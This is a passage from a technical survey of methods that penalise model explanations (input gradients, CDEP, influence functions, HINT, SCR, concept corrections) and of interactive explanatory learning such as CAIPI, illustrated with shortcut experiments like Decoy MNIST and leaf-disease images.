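
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)).

The derivative of log p with respect to feature d is (1 − p)w_d, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p·w_d. Adding them gives

∂/∂x_d [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p)w_d.

If the mask marks only the decoy, the penalty for one example is (1 − 2p)²w₂², before scaling by λ₁. With p = 0.9, a decoy weight of 2 gives a penalty of (−0.8 × 2)² = 2.56, and a weight of 0.5 gives (−0.8 × 0.5)² = 0.16.

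Two models receive the same positive training example, with x₁ = x₂ = 1. Model A relies mainly on the decoy and model B mainly on the relevant feature.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of relevant feature | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Weight of decoy | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Probability of correct label | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Explanation penalty, before scaling | 2.56 | 0.16 |
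| Probability of correct label if the decoy changes to −1 | 0.14 | 0.77 |

Both models have a total score of 2.2 and therefore the same cross-entropy, so the label gives no reason to prefer either. The explanation penalty is much lower for model B, and only model B still classifies the example correctly when the decoy reverses.

When p = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so the penalty vanishes no matter how large the decoy's weight is, even though this is where the decoy affects the probability most. With a weight of 2, the derivative of p with respect to the decoy is 0.5 at p = 0.5, compared with 0.18 at p = 0.9.

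Ross and Doshi-Velez's interpretation helps explain this. They call the gradient of the summed log probability "certainty sensitivity" because, apart from a constant factor, the sum measures how far the prediction is from giving every class an equal chance. The penalty discourages the model from relying on features that change its certainty. At p = 0.5 certainty is at its minimum, so a small change in p in either direction has no first-order effect on it.

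With more than two classes, the penalty can also be zero when the model's predictions are far from uniform. Suppose a digit classifier gives 3 and 7 a probability of 0.5 each, and a decoy raises the score for 3 by as much as it lowers the score for 7. The two effects on the summed log probability cancel, so the decoy can determine which digit the model predicts without adding to the penalty. Ross and colleagues chose the sum because it gave slightly more stable results than the log probability of the top class, and they didn't try penalising the gradients of individual classes.

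In a logistic model, the gap at p = 0.5 matters little because all examples share one decoy weight, and the penalty on confident examples keeps that weight small. A neural network's gradient can differ from one input to the next, so a penalty on confident examples may not constrain it on uncertain ones.

### Planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. For two of the tests, they built datasets with a known shortcut to check whether the penalty stopped the networks from relying on it.

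Decoy MNIST adds a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so every 3 has a square of shade 180. In the test images, the shade is random.

On the original digits, the network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing. On the digits with squares, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. In one test image, the network mistook a 7 for a 3 because of the square. When Ross and colleagues trained the network with the penalty and a mask marking the squares, test accuracy returned to its level on the original digits.

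Iris-Cancer is a tabular dataset used to test the same idea. Each of its 100 rows combines four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements from a breast tumour, and one species is always paired with one diagnosis. A network can therefore predict the label from the flower, the tumour or both. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits of the data was 92%, and it fell to 81% without the flower measurements in the test rows. After training with a penalty on those four features, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

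This dataset also served as a check on the explanations themselves. The fall in accuracy had shown that the network used the flower measurements, and input gradients revealed this. LIME picked out only one important feature, and it came from the tumour data. Someone relying on LIME would not have known which features to penalise. (Ross and colleagues suspect that continuous measurements are an especially hard case for LIME, which works best when it can hide meaningful chunks of an input.)

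A third dataset has two valid rules and no misleading one. Its images are 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours. In one class, all four corners have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither condition holds. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time, from different random starting points. When the mask marked the corners as irrelevant, the network learned the top-row rule instead. The switch was gradual, and the network used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of annotated examples.

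The network needed about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset, to switch fully. But 50 were enough if every batch, the small group of examples processed before each update, included annotated examples. If batches of 256 were drawn at random from about 20,000 images, roughly half would contain none of the 50, and the penalty would have no effect on those updates. So a team with few annotations may gain more by repeating them than by collecting new ones.

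On the same images, a mask could either reduce or increase the amount of training data the network needed. With every pixel except the corners marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Marking only the top-row pixels also helped, as did marking everything except them. But marking only the corners as irrelevant reduced accuracy until the training set was fairly large. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, since three pixels can differ in 24 ways while four corners can match in only four. When a penalty stops a model from using an easy rule, the model has to learn a harder one and may need more labels to do so.

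These experiments are good evidence that the penalty can change which features a small network uses, because the test data separate the rules and the researchers knew what the network should do. They are weaker evidence about ordinary datasets, because the researchers had planted the shortcut and could mark it exactly, whereas an annotator usually has to notice a shortcut before marking it.

### Finding other models without annotations

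If nobody knows what to mark as irrelevant, Ross and colleagues suggest building the mask from the model's own gradients, a procedure they call "find-another-explanation". The developer trains a model normally, computes its input gradients on the training data, and marks the largest ones as irrelevant. A second model, trained with this mask, must predict the labels some other way. The developer then adds the second model's largest gradients to the mask, trains a third model, and so on. The researchers often marked gradients at least 67% as large as the largest, which was usually 2–5% of all the gradients.

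The process stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. An expert then inspects the models and chooses the one with the best explanations. The expert can start with the examples on which the models disagree, because the training labels don't determine how to classify them.

On the coloured images, the first model used the corner rule and the second used the top-row rule. The third model did no better than guessing, and its explanations were mostly noise. On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the accuracy achieved with the original digits, although some of the last models began using the squares again.

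The method also produced different models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts, where the task was to classify posts as coming from a discussion group about atheism or one about Christianity. The first model was 94% accurate. Its gradients sensibly linked "church" and "service" to Christianity, but also linked "13" to Christianity and "edu" to atheism. Later models generally kept high training accuracy, while their test accuracy varied. They relied on different words, mostly sensible ones, and no single model was obviously the right one.

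The procedure still requires human knowledge, but only when someone has to choose a model. The researchers could see that it succeeded on Decoy MNIST only because they had test images with random shades. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, suggest choosing the model with a small out-of-distribution validation set or an expert's inspection. Judging a handful of models may still take much less work than annotating thousands of examples.

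Building the mask one model at a time can also fail. Ross gives the example of two features that are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature alone would separate the classes, but the first network tends to use both, with a diagonal boundary. Both gradients are then large everywhere, so the mask fills with ones, and the resulting uniform penalty does not push the next model toward a different rule.

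His solution is to train the models at the same time and penalise any similarity between their gradients. If v and w are two models' input gradients on the same example, the penalty is

(v·w)² / ((v·v)(w·w) + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is essentially the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is near 1 if they point along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Two networks trained this way learned one horizontal and one vertical boundary, each using a single feature.

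Teney and colleagues used a similar penalty on larger collections of models. In one test, each image was a collage of small pictures of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object or animal, any one of which was enough to predict the label. Ordinary networks always used the handwritten digit, and did no better than chance when it no longer predicted the label. This was true even when the researchers trained 32 of them with different popular regularisation methods. Training 32 models together, with a penalty on aligned gradients, produced some that used patterns the ordinary networks ignored.

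### Setting the penalty when validation data share the shortcut

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ₁ when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. If the validation images in Decoy MNIST had the same informative squares as the training images, validation accuracy would probably be highest with λ₁ set to zero.

Ross and colleagues recommend setting λ₁ without regard to validation accuracy, by increasing it until the "right answers" term (the cross-entropy) and the "right reasons" term (the penalty) are about equal in size. If the penalty is much smaller, training can reduce the loss further by using the shortcut. If it is much larger, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the model does no better than random guessing, because a model that gives the same output for every input has zero gradients and so incurs no penalty.

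In Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez's experiments, test accuracy was highest when the label loss and the weighted gradient penalty were similar in size at the start of training, though a tenfold mismatch made little difference. For most experiments this meant setting the penalty's weight, λ₁, to 1,000. That value may not suit other data, because gradients depend on the units of the features. If a developer changes the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 without changing the model's predictions, each gradient becomes 255 times smaller and the squared penalty about 65,000 times smaller. Choosing λ₁ so that the two terms start at similar sizes corrects for this.

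The rule needs no out-of-distribution data, so it is practical in the situations where the penalty is most useful. But Ross and colleagues used test sets without the shortcut to confirm that it worked, and they tried it on only a few small problems. Matching the terms also sets the penalty just as high when the mask is wrong, for example when an annotator has marked a real symptom as irrelevant.

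### Pixels and local behaviour

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a mask can be hard to specify when people can't easily interpret individual features. The flower measurements in Iris-Cancer are easy to mark because they occupy four named columns. Few people could say whether a particular pixel should affect a classification, and the numbers that represent a word inside a language model are even harder to judge. A mask over pixels also can't isolate a shortcut that covers the whole picture, such as a colour tint.

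Ross tried a possible solution on images of white squares, in which large squares always had light backgrounds and small squares dark ones. An ordinary network used both size and background, and scored about 75% on each of two test sets where only one of them predicted the label. He then trained another network to compress each image into a few numbers that represented size and background separately. He trained two classifiers on these numbers instead of pixels, with the penalty on similar gradients. Each was almost perfect on one test set and at chance on the other. An annotator could mark "background colour" in such a representation with a single entry. But someone must first build the representation, and Ross used labels for size and background to do so.

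Input gradients are also limited because they describe only what happens very close to one input. Ross and colleagues call them "first-order explanations" and note that they can be zero far from a decision boundary, even for features that matter. Ross found that very strong penalties on a simple two-dimensional problem could lead the network to exploit this by setting its gradients to zero in some regions, usually near the edge of the training data.

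In principle, a network could use the shortcut in Decoy MNIST without incurring any penalty. The squares in the training images have only ten shades of grey, spaced 25 apart. The network's output could stay constant under small changes around each shade and switch to a different digit somewhere between one shade and the next. Its gradients on the squares would then be zero for every training image, even though it identified every digit from the square.

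The small networks of 2017 evidently didn't learn such a function, since their test accuracy recovered. Later researchers proved that a penalty on local gradients can fail to control a model's wider behaviour. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) therefore penalise the gradients across a neighbourhood of each training image. On their version of Decoy MNIST, average accuracy was 63.9% without a penalty, 92.2% with the 2017 penalty and 97.0% with the best of their own penalties.

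## Penalties on other measures of importance

Researchers soon tried to replace the raw input gradient, which is local and often noisy, and to find alternatives to marking pixels. Some of the new methods measure a feature's importance better, while others mainly change what a person has to annotate.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, object that gradients are zero wherever a model's output is flat. For example, the output of the one-feature model f(x) = min(x, 1) rises until x reaches 1 and then stays constant. At x = 2 the gradient is zero even though x alone determines the output, so a gradient penalty would have no effect there.

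An older attribution method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a reference input and averages the gradient along the straight line between them. With a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. But someone has to choose the reference, and if it is an all-black image, black pixels always get an attribution of zero. The method also needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, which is too slow to repeat throughout training.

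Expected gradients take their references from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Erion and colleagues found that one random reference per example was enough, because the errors average out over many training steps. This adds only one gradient calculation per step. It should also make it harder for a network to avoid the penalty by having flat regions around the training images, because expected gradients sample the points between images as well.

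Erion and colleagues call any penalty that expresses an expectation about attributions an "attribution prior". Their own priors need no masks. One penalises differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects and animals, it more than doubled accuracy on very noisy test images but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 93% to 85%. When the team limited the drop in accuracy on clean images to 1%, the gain on noisy ones was modest.

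Another prior penalises differences between the attributions of genes that interact. It improved predictions of how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs, but the gain disappeared when the team replaced the real network of gene interactions with a random one. This is good evidence that the biological knowledge caused the gain, since the random network imposed the same kind of penalty. Applying the real network to raw gradients gave no significant improvement. A third prior, which favours models that rely on few features, helped predict ten-year survival from the records of only 100 patients. Of these tests, only the one with noisy images used OOD data, and none involved a known shortcut.

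### Contextual decomposition

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise the contribution of a whole region instead of separate pixels. They use contextual decomposition, which divides the input into a chosen group of features and everything else, and tracks the two parts through each layer of the network. At the end, the class scores equal β + γ, where β is the contribution of the chosen group and γ is the remainder. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), adds this term to the training loss:

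λ Σᵢ Σ_S ‖β(xᵢ,S) − tᵢ,S‖₁.

S is a group of features in example i, and t is the importance the developer thinks S should have. If S is a shortcut, t is zero.

CDEP calculates β in a forward pass, so training needs no gradient of a gradient. A developer who freezes the early layers and trains only the last few can also skip most of the backward pass. Without frozen layers, CDEP was slower than the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues in Rieger and colleagues' own measurements. One pass through Decoy MNIST took 4.7 seconds with no penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty, 17.1 with CDEP and 17.8 with expected gradients. Erion and colleagues dispute the result for expected gradients, their own method. They attribute it to errors in the re-implementation and say that expected gradients often train faster than CDEP.

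The main experiment used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, of which 2,282 showed cancer. About half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, beside them, and none of the cancers did. Rieger and colleagues wrote a program to find the patches by colour, so nobody had to draw masks. They then set the patches' target importance to zero. The table gives averages over three runs. F1 combines the share of predicted cancers that are real with the share of real cancers that the network finds.

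| Training | AUC, test images without patches | F1, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, with patch images removed from training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

CDEP was best, though only slightly better than discarding the photographs with patches. The poor result for the gradient penalty is weak evidence against it, because the team had too little memory to use large batches or search widely for good settings. The dataset also had no photographs of cancers with patches beside them, so the test couldn't measure the most dangerous error, which would be to dismiss a cancer because of a patch.

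The networks had also learned to use rulers as a shortcut. By a rough count, rulers appeared in 13% of the cancer photographs and 5% of the others, and the network trained with CDEP still used them because nobody had marked them. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) later tested six correction methods on skin photographs from the same archive, with patch images removed from the test set. None improved on the ordinary network's accuracy of 88.4%.

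CDEP can also use knowledge that isn't tied to a particular part of the input. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit in MNIST its own colour and inverted the colours in the test images. A single pixel can show colour but not shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels but not those of groups of pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. With expected gradients it reached 10.0%, which is chance, and with the gradient penalty it stayed at 0.2%. When film-review sentences used for training contained a planted word that indicated the label, CDEP raised accuracy on test sentences without a planted word from 56.6% to 75.4%.

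The target importance can also be nonzero. The team trained a network to predict whether defendants would reoffend while giving more importance to race and its interactions with other features. The share of Black defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend fell from 47% to 39%, and the share of white defendants fell from 22% to 20%. Hiding race from the network reduced the share for Black defendants only to 44%.

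CDEP's gains may not always come from the annotator's knowledge. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on Decoy MNIST with masks that marked an arbitrary area instead of the grey square. Correct masks raised CDEP's accuracy by 18.2 points and arbitrary masks raised it by 17.8. For the gradient penalty, the gains were 19.9 and 3.3 points, respectively.

### Influence functions

An input gradient treats the trained model as fixed. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, also consider how the model would have changed if a training example had been slightly different. An influence function estimates this as

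H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇_θ L(z, θ),

where L is the loss on training example z, θ stands for the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. H is enormous for a modern network: with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries. Shao and colleagues therefore replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which removes the information about curvature and leaves only the mixed derivative ∇ₓ∇_θ L. They multiply the resulting score for each feature by its input gradient, and penalise the square of the product where a mask marks the feature as irrelevant.

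Training on Decoy MNIST took 9 minutes, compared with 7 for the gradient penalty, but the network had only two hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. Friedrich and colleagues used larger networks and found the method very demanding. They also had to cap the loss to keep training stable.

Shao and colleagues tested two shortcuts already present in real data. A classifier of horses and dogs relied on the source tags printed on some photographs, and a classifier of diseased plants relied on the background around the leaves. The researchers scrambled either the region marked as irrelevant or everything else. A model that uses the right evidence should do well when the irrelevant region is scrambled and badly when the rest is. With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

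| Test images | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, source tag scrambled | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Animals, everything else scrambled | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Plants, background scrambled | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Plants, leaf scrambled | 70% | 54% | 51% |

On the plants, the influence penalty gave the best result in both tests. On the animals, it gave the best accuracy without the tags (84%), but the network still reached 76% when the animal was scrambled, slightly more than the ordinary network. Shao and colleagues count this as a success because 84% is higher than 76%. The 76% also suggests that the network could still use the tags, and the gradient penalty did better on that test.

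*Influence Tuning* (2021) describes a related procedure for text. In a controlled test, the procedure removed the effect of misleading patterns better than adversarial training did.

### Ranking the objects in a picture

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. Models often rely on the question alone, for example by calling bananas yellow whether or not they are ripe. The VQA-CP dataset tests for this by giving the training and test questions different distributions of answers. For example, the most common answer to "What sport…" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in testing.

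Two methods tried to make models use the picture more. Both start with a model that detects objects and represents each one as a vector v. They measure how sensitive an answer a is to an object with

S(a, v) = (∇_v P(a))ᵀ1.

P(a) is the model's score for the answer, and 1 is a vector of ones, so S is the sum of the gradient's components. Large effects can cancel in this sum, so a gradient of (3, −3) gives S = 0.

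Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used human attention maps, which exist for about 6% of the data. To make them, people had looked at a blurred picture and sharpened the parts they needed to answer the question. HINT ranks the objects by human attention and by S for the correct answer. It then adds up the differences in sensitivity over all pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order:

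L_HINT = Σ |S(a, v′) − S(a, v)|,

where v matters more than v′ to people but less to the model. Selvaraju and colleagues compare rankings because human scores lie between 0 and 1 while sensitivities have no fixed scale. They add the usual loss for answering correctly, and training requires second derivatives.

HINT's ranking loss on gradient-based scores raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same loss to the model's attention weights, which it uses to select objects, gave 39.4%. To see why, the team hid objects one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient-based scores but only 0.10 with the attention weights. A model can give an object a high attention weight and then make little use of it in later layers.

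Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, drop the full ranking. Their method, SCR, needs only a set I of objects that probably includes the relevant one. With a* as the correct answer, the first part of the loss is

L_infl = min_{v∈I} Σ_{u∉I} max(S(a*, u) − S(a*, v), 0).

It penalises the model when objects outside the set matter more than the best candidate inside it. Call that candidate v*. The other part concerns B, a group of up to five wrong answers that the model prefers to the correct one:

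L_crit = Σ_{a∈B} w(a)(S(a, v*) − S(a*, v*)).

The weight w(a) is small when the wrong answer means nearly the same as the correct one, as "cattle" does for "cow".

Suppose an image shows a man eating a banana, and the answer "banana" has a sensitivity of 0.3 to the banana, 0.5 to the table and 0.1 to his shirt. If the set I contains only the banana, L_infl is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the model prefers "hot dog", which has a sensitivity of 0.6 to the banana, L_crit is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 times the weight. Training should then make the banana count more towards "banana" and less towards "hot dog".

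Wu and Mooney report that SCR raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 49.2% with attention maps and to 49.5% with written explanations. Accuracy reached 48.5% when they built I from the nouns in the question and answer, without human explanations. Later researchers disputed that HINT and SCR improved accuracy by making better use of the picture, because random regions worked about as well.

The original results already gave some reason for doubt. With written explanations, SCR raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 42.7% to 72.4%, but accuracy on counting questions fell by one point and accuracy on all other questions rose by only two. HINT's gains had the same pattern. A model could improve on yes/no questions by changing how often it answers "yes", without making better use of the image. Training with HINT raised the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human attention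 from −0.09 to only 0.18.

### Corrections about concepts

A mask over pixels can't express "ignore colour", because an object's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) lets a person correct the model in terms of attributes. One network turns the picture into a table that lists each object's colour, shape, size, material and position, and another predicts the class from the table. Integrated gradients give each entry an attribution, and the person marks entries as relevant or irrelevant. The explanation penalty works as before, with a mask over the table.

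They tested this on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in training and validation images but can be any colour in test images. An ordinary image classifier scored over 99% on validation images and 70.3% on test images. Masks marking the relevant objects raised the test score only to 70.8%, since the classifier could look at the right cube and still rely on its colour. The table-based model scored 81.7% without corrections and 91.3% with them.

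Those corrections supplied the true rule for each class. In another test, Stammer and colleagues used a single rule for every image, that grey should never matter. Accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are the same size, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%, apparently because of the rule.

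Writing a rule like this takes far less work than drawing thousands of masks. But the network that fills in the table had already learned to recognise the attributes from labelled scenes, and few real datasets have such labels. Stammer and colleagues also simulated the person giving feedback.

### Directions inside a network

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, correct concepts inside an ordinary network, without a table of attributes. A developer labels images by whether they contain the shortcut, such as a collar in a portrait. At a chosen layer, each image x produces a vector of activations a(x). The team calculates a direction

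h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

where t is 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 otherwise, and the bars denote averages. This direction points from the average activations of images without the shortcut to those of images with it. The penalty is

(∇ₐ[m · f(a(x))] · h)²,

where f is the part of the network above the chosen layer and m gives each class a weight. The penalty is small if moving the activations slightly along h leaves the weighted output unchanged. The team freezes all layers up to the chosen one, so that h keeps its meaning, and trains the rest for ten more epochs.

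The weights in m can restrict the correction to one class. To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues randomly set each weight to 1 or −1 for every example. This also solves the cancellation problem in the 2017 gradient penalty. If a shortcut raises one class's score by one unit and lowers another's by the same amount, the penalty is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2.

Many researchers find the direction h by training a linear classifier to separate the two groups of images, but the direction that separates them best may differ from the direction in which the shortcut moves the activations. Dreyer and colleagues checked this by planting shortcuts in images and measuring how the activations changed. The cosine similarity with the average change was above 0.9 for their direction and below 0.6 for directions from linear classifiers and other regression methods.

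They report correcting models effectively on four datasets. Three had planted shortcuts: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a nearly invisible message hidden in the pixel values of skin photographs, and a timestamp on everyday photographs. The fourth was a collection of celebrity portraits, where the network had learned without any planted shortcut to treat a collar as evidence against blond hair. Judging by the attribution maps, the 2017 penalty worked on timestamps and collars but tended to fail on brightness and hidden messages. Those two shortcuts cover the whole image, so the mask had to cover it too and couldn't indicate what to ignore. The new penalty needs only a yes/no label for each image, but it is still based on a local gradient, so it too can vanish where the output is flat.

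### Checking and costs

The attribution method a developer penalises will tend to look better after training than other methods do. On Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the grey square each attribution method highlighted. Training with the 2017 penalty reduced the figure from 23.1% to zero for input gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME, which the training had not used. A developer should therefore check a corrected model with a different attribution method, and preferably with out-of-distribution data too.

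| Method | Explanation used | Annotation needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | Input gradient | Mask marking irrelevant features | Second backward pass |
| Attribution priors (Erion and colleagues) | Expected gradients | None for smoothness or sparsity; a network of related features for the gene prior | At least one more gradient per step, and differentiation through it |
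| CDEP (Rieger and colleagues) | Contextual decomposition | Groups of features with target importance, sometimes found by a program | Extra forward calculation; cheaper with early layers frozen |
| Influence penalty (Shao and colleagues) | Simplified influence function times input gradient | Mask marking irrelevant features | Mixed derivatives over inputs and parameters; heavy for large networks |
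| HINT (Selvaraju and colleagues) | Sensitivity to each object | Human attention maps for about 6% of the data | Second derivatives |
| SCR (Wu and Mooney) | Sensitivity to each object | Set of probably relevant objects, from people or from nouns in the question and answer | Second derivatives, for several answers |
| Concept corrections (Stammer and colleagues) | Integrated gradients over a table of attributes | Rules about attributes, plus labels to train the network that fills in the table | Several gradients per example, and a separate network for the table |
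| Concept directions (Dreyer and colleagues) | Gradient along a direction in one layer | Label for each image: shortcut present or absent | Second derivatives in the upper layers only |

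## Correcting a model's explanations interactively

A shortcut may be hard to notice in the raw data, so in explanatory interactive learning (XIL) a person checks the model's explanations during training. The person has to recognise a bad reason when it appears, but doesn't have to list every one in advance.

### Editing a model's weights

Early systems of this kind let people edit the model directly. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) held that users should be able to debug the rules a program learns from them. A later prototype, EluciDebug, sorted email with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that combines evidence from individual words. It showed users which words counted towards "work" or "personal", and by how much, and let them raise or lower the weight of any word. Teso and colleagues contrast this with relabelling, where a user can tell the program that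 a colleague's message about baseball is personal but cannot directly control which words the program will rely on afterwards.

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) reports that EluciDebug increased participants' understanding of the system by 52%. Participants also corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional system.

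Their principles include always honouring the user's feedback and making changes easy to reverse. Naive Bayes makes both fairly easy, because each word has its own weights. A neural network has no single weight for "the tag in the corner of the photograph", so correcting its reliance on the tag requires retraining, which may not fully remove it.

### The CAIPI loop

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a version that works with any classifier. They called it CAIPI, after the caipirinha, because it uses the explanation method LIME. It starts with some labelled examples and a larger pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats these steps:

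1. The program chooses an unlabelled example, typically one about which the model is uncertain.
2. The model predicts a label.
3. LIME lists the components, such as words or image regions, that contributed most to the prediction.
4. A person checks the prediction and the explanation, and corrects them if necessary.
5. The program adds the example and any correction to the training data, and retrains the model.

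The loop ends when the model is good enough or the budget of questions runs out.

The person's response in step 4 depends on whether the prediction and the explanation are right. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. Teso and Kersting assume that the explanation is then wrong too, but don't ask the person to correct it. If both are right, the person has nothing to correct. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the listed components that should not matter. Earlier interactive methods that asked only for labels could not handle this last case.

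Choosing examples the model is uncertain about may work against the purpose of the loop. A model with a reliable shortcut will often be confident, so the person may rarely see the examples it gets right for the wrong reason. EluciDebug left the choice of examples to the user.

In *Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings*, Gramelt, Höfer and Schmid (2024) extended the loop for inspecting metal parts so that users also correct the explanations of wrong predictions. After a wrong prediction, users see two similar images, one from the same class and one from the other, so they can check whether the mistake is part of a pattern.

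### From a correction to new training examples

CAIPI converts each correction into "counterexamples". For every component the person marked, the program makes several copies of the example, changes that component in each copy, and keeps the label. The new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class. (The last option won't help if the shortcut has the same value throughout the class.)

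Take a linear SVM with no constant term and two features, the first relevant and the second a shortcut. Its only training example is (1, 1), with a positive label. The margin requires w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. The prediction is right, but the explanation lists both features, and the person marks the second as irrelevant. CAIPI adds the copy (1, −1) with the same positive label, which requires

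w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1.

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The first model would have given (1, −1) a score of 0, on the boundary, while the corrected model ignores the second feature.

Zaidan and colleagues made contrast documents by removing evidence, and trained the model to give them a lower score. Counterexamples instead change something that is not evidence and keep the label the same, which directly trains the model not to rely on the shortcut. Because counterexamples change only the data, they also work with models that have no gradients.

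It is difficult to make copies that don't introduce a new cue. Gramelt and colleagues point out that in photographs of welds, a classifier may mistake a blacked-out area for a defect. They used images of other metal surfaces as backgrounds for their new examples.

### Tests of CAIPI

Teso and Kersting first tested the counterexamples without the interactive loop. They added grey corner squares, like those in Decoy MNIST, to a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. An ordinary network scored 48% on test images whose squares had random shades. Adding one counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and adding three or five raised it to 85%, about the same as with the gradient penalty.

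They then ran the loop with a simulated user who never made a mistake. On the coloured 5 × 5 images, where two rules fit all the labels, an SVM trained to use few features moved towards whichever rule the simulated user preferred. A standard SVM hardly changed and went on using both rules.

On posts about atheism and Christianity, corrections made the model's explanations match a list of relevant words more closely. But a feature-selection program compiled the list, so the list could have included shortcuts that happened to predict the labels.

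In the small human study, 17 students watched a system learn to classify 3 × 3 black-and-white images but did not correct it. An image was positive if both top corners were white. The system's predictions were the same in all three sessions, wrong for the first three rounds and right for the last two. Without explanations, 6 of the 17 students believed the system had learned the correct rule. When the explanations settled on the two corners, 11 believed this, and when they never settled on them, only 2 did.

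*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) redesigned this study for 106 people, who each saw 30 images classified with increasing accuracy. Belief that the system had learned the correct rule rose significantly in the group shown no explanations and in the group shown correct ones. It did not rise significantly in the group whose explanations came to show a wrong rule, even though the system's accuracy reached 100%. This last group also scored lower than the other two on a general trust questionnaire. The tests found no significant difference between the group shown correct explanations and the group shown none.

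### Diseased leaves on agar

Schramowski and colleagues' main example was a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. They had 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some from healthy plants and some from plants infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. Each image recorded many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, yet a network reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and infected samples).

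The team thought this was suspiciously high for such a hard problem. They examined the network with Grad-CAM, which uses activations and gradients in the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse heat map. For infected samples, the map highlighted the agar, the nutrient gel under the discs, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements showed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

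A plant physiologist judged that the background was never a valid reason. This one judgment was enough to produce a mask for every image, with 1 marking the background as irrelevant and 0 marking the leaf. The team then retrained the network with a version of the gradient penalty that acts on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. They simulated only one round of correction, which gives little evidence of how many rounds a person would normally need.

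The team had no images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background of the test images with uniform values. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of whole images | 50% (chance) | 82% |

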